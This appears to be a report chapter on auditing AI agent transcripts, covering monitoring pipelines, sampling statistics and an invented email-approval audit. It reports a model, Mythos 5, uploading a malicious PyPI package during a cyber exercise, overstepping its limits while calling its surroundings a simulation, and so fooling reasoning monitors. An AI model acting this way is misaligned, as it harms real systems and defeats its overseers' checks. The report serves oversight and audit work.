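After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

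Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. People can read the few that remain after the automated stages and check samples of the rest. Anthropic's staff read through flagged results in their investigation but couldn't verify every judgement a model made.

The first stage should flag too many transcripts rather than too few, because later stages can dismiss a false alarm but can't recover a discarded transcript. The accounting firm might begin with a rule that flags every email to a new address, then have a model compare those emails with the client's instructions and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

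OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar system for the company's internal use of its models. The system starts with probes that examine a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews transcripts and an agent that investigates further. People respond to the findings.

Models that review transcripts can be misled by the text. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A human or machine reviewer can reduce this risk by judging the tool calls and their results before reading the agent's explanation.

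A monitor's published accuracy also depends on how it was tested. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test examples.

### What the transcripts could not settle

The transcript of the PyPI incident has almost 1,900 actions, and investigators could establish in detail what Mythos 5 did, but it was much harder to tell whether the model knew it was attacking real systems. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims when its only evidence was the model's own statements.

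The company had tested those statements in several ways. It showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also rewound the transcript to chosen points, changed the evidence and let the model continue. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the share of attempts in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test in about 45% of attempts, about the same as without those signs. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never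 uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The model's answers varied with the wording and framing of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic concluded that the model's reading of the evidence was biased, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

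AISI ran its own simulations of the incident it had discovered. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such tests because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

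Rewinding a run requires a full transcript and continued access to the same model, which an office may lose when its supplier retires the model. But many claims don't depend on what the model believed. To check whether a person approved an email, for example, an auditor needs to know what the agent sent and what the person approved.

### How many runs to read

A search for known signs of trouble will miss a violation that has none of them, so an auditor should also read some runs chosen at random. If a share *p* of all runs contain a violation, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include at least one is `1 − (1 − p)^n`, the same formula used for probing a tool. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including one.

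The reader must also notice the violation. If the chance of noticing one is *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

`1 − (1 − p × d)^n`

A reader who notices half of the violations has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300) of catching at least one in 300 runs, and would need to read 598 runs to get back to 95%. Half may be too high for subtle problems, since people in Dai and colleagues' experiment noticed only 37% of altered logs.

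| Runs with a violation | Runs read | Chance of finding one if the reader notices all | Chance if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Suppose the auditor reads 300 runs and finds no violations. The true violation rate is probably below 1% if the auditor never misses a violation, and probably below 2% if the auditor misses half. An office with 10,000 runs a year, ten of them with violations, would pass this audit about 74% of the time even if the auditor missed nothing, so a clean sample can't support a claim about every email.

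The formula assumes that the draws are independent, meaning that choosing one run doesn't affect which others the auditor chooses. Suppose an office had 100 runs a day for 100 days, and a bad update caused violations in all 100 runs on one day, with none on the other days. The overall violation rate is 1%. An auditor who picks 300 runs at random from the whole period has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the bad runs. An auditor who picks three whole days at random also reads 300 runs, but has only a 3% chance of including that day.

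The reader's mistakes have to be independent too. If every violation is of the same kind, and there is a 50% chance that the reader can't recognise that kind, the chance of finding one in 300 runs is half of 95%, or about 48%. Reading more runs barely helps. A second reader with different training, or a program that applies a different rule, would be more useful.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find very rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review contained an intrusion, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, someone would have had to read about 55,000 runs.

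An auditor who knows where problems are likely can sample those runs more heavily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI found only one among the other 79. Ten runs drawn at random from all 122 would have had a 59% chance of including at least one affected run, compared with 93% for ten drawn at random from the Mythos 5 runs. In an office, the first runs after an update deserve heavier sampling.

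### Audits as a deterrent

An operator who can't predict which runs an auditor will read has a reason to follow the rules in all of them, but only if the evidence still exists when the auditor arrives. Gans and Holden examine this condition in a model of random audits, published as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in October 2026. Their model is economic theory, not a measurement of how operators behave.

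The deterrent can weaken quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor reads 10% of runs, half of the relevant records survive, and the auditor notices half of the violations in them. A given violation then has a 2.5% chance of discovery (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50). Doubling the number of runs read would raise this to 5%. Keeping all the records would have the same effect and may cost much less.

More automated monitoring doesn't necessarily help either. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) argue that when people have to review what an AI monitor flags, partial investment in monitoring can create congestion instead of deterring violations. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the number of violations the monitor detects. Cloudflare's unfiltered alerts caused a similar problem.

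If losing a record had no consequences, an operator with something to hide would have a reason to lose it. An auditor can report the loss itself as a failure, but the loss doesn't prove that the record would have shown a violation.

### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates this difference with an invented audit of the March claim about policy P-7, which requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. The audit has five states, each with different evidence.

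In **State A**, the auditor has only the manifest. It allows the agent to email any address but contains no record of emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true without the logs.

**State B: three records agree.** For email tx-19, the agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server logged that a user named Alvarez approved this grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later and computed a matching hash itself. This email complied, and three separately written records support that finding. To support the whole claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March the same way.

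**State C** is a confirmation without a grant. Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains Alvarez's confirmation in the chat window but no reference to a grant. The gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers the email. Under P-7, a confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count, so the email broke the policy and contradicts the March claim. This verdict rests on the server's log. Even so, Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email.

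**State D: a lost log.** The agent's log entry for email tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data to new storage. The finding is undecidable, and only recovering that log could change it.

**State E: a signed log with an email missing.** The agent's log passes verification but lacks the fourth external email in the gateway's log, and the server has no grant for that email. If the agent sent it, the email breaks the policy for the same reason as tx-23. However, a member of staff could have used the agent's account, and the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The finding stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

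| State | Finding | Record that decides it, or would |
|---|---|---|
| A: manifest only | March claim undecidable | Logs of what the agent sent |
| B: tx-19 | Email complied | Matching agent, server and gateway logs |
| C: tx-23 | Email broke P-7, March claim contradicted | Complete server log with no grant |
| D: tx-31 | Email undecidable | The lost hour of the server's log |
| E: fourth email | Email undecidable | The gateway's record of which program connected |

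The overall verdict is "contradicted" because tx-23 is enough on its own. Without that email, the verdict would have been "undecidable", however many others had matched.

The records contain no grant for either tx-23 or tx-31. The server's log was complete when Alvarez confirmed tx-23, so a valid grant would have appeared in it. But for tx-31, the firm may have lost a valid grant, or nobody may have approved the email. The surviving records would be the same either way, so an auditor who reported a violation for tx-31 would be guessing.

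A client could reasonably object that this rule rewards a firm for losing its logs. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. The parties can settle this by changing the claim. If the contract requires the firm to produce a grant for every email, not just to have obtained one, tx-31 is a breach whether or not someone approved it. They have to agree on this before the audit, because applying the stricter rule afterwards would hold the firm to a promise it hadn't made.

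### The order of checks

An auditor of the accounting firm could work in the following order. Each check affects how much the later ones can establish.

1. **Claim.** Write the claim out in a form that can be checked, and agree on it with the firm before opening any log.
2. **Version.** Find the manifest in force on each date and compare it with the versions in the log and the server's start-up measurements. If version 3.4 replaced version 3.3 on 3 November, test results for the old version may not apply after that date.
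3. **Integrity.** Verify every entry, not just the last tag, against a checkpoint from outside the firm. If the check fails partway through, the entries up to the last matching checkpoint are still usable.
4. **Completeness.** Compare the agent's log with the gateway's in both directions, and confirm that the approval log has no lost hours. The auditor should do this before reading the entries closely, because a tidy log can make an omission easy to overlook.
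5. **Content.** Have a program apply the decision rule to every email. Then have people read the runs it flagged and a random sample of the others, starting with the agent's actions.
6. **Verdict.** Decide each email first and then the claim as a whole.
7. **Gaps.** For every undecidable finding, name the missing record, its writer and the change that would provide it next time.

Zhao also recommends having the gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers each email, which would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.
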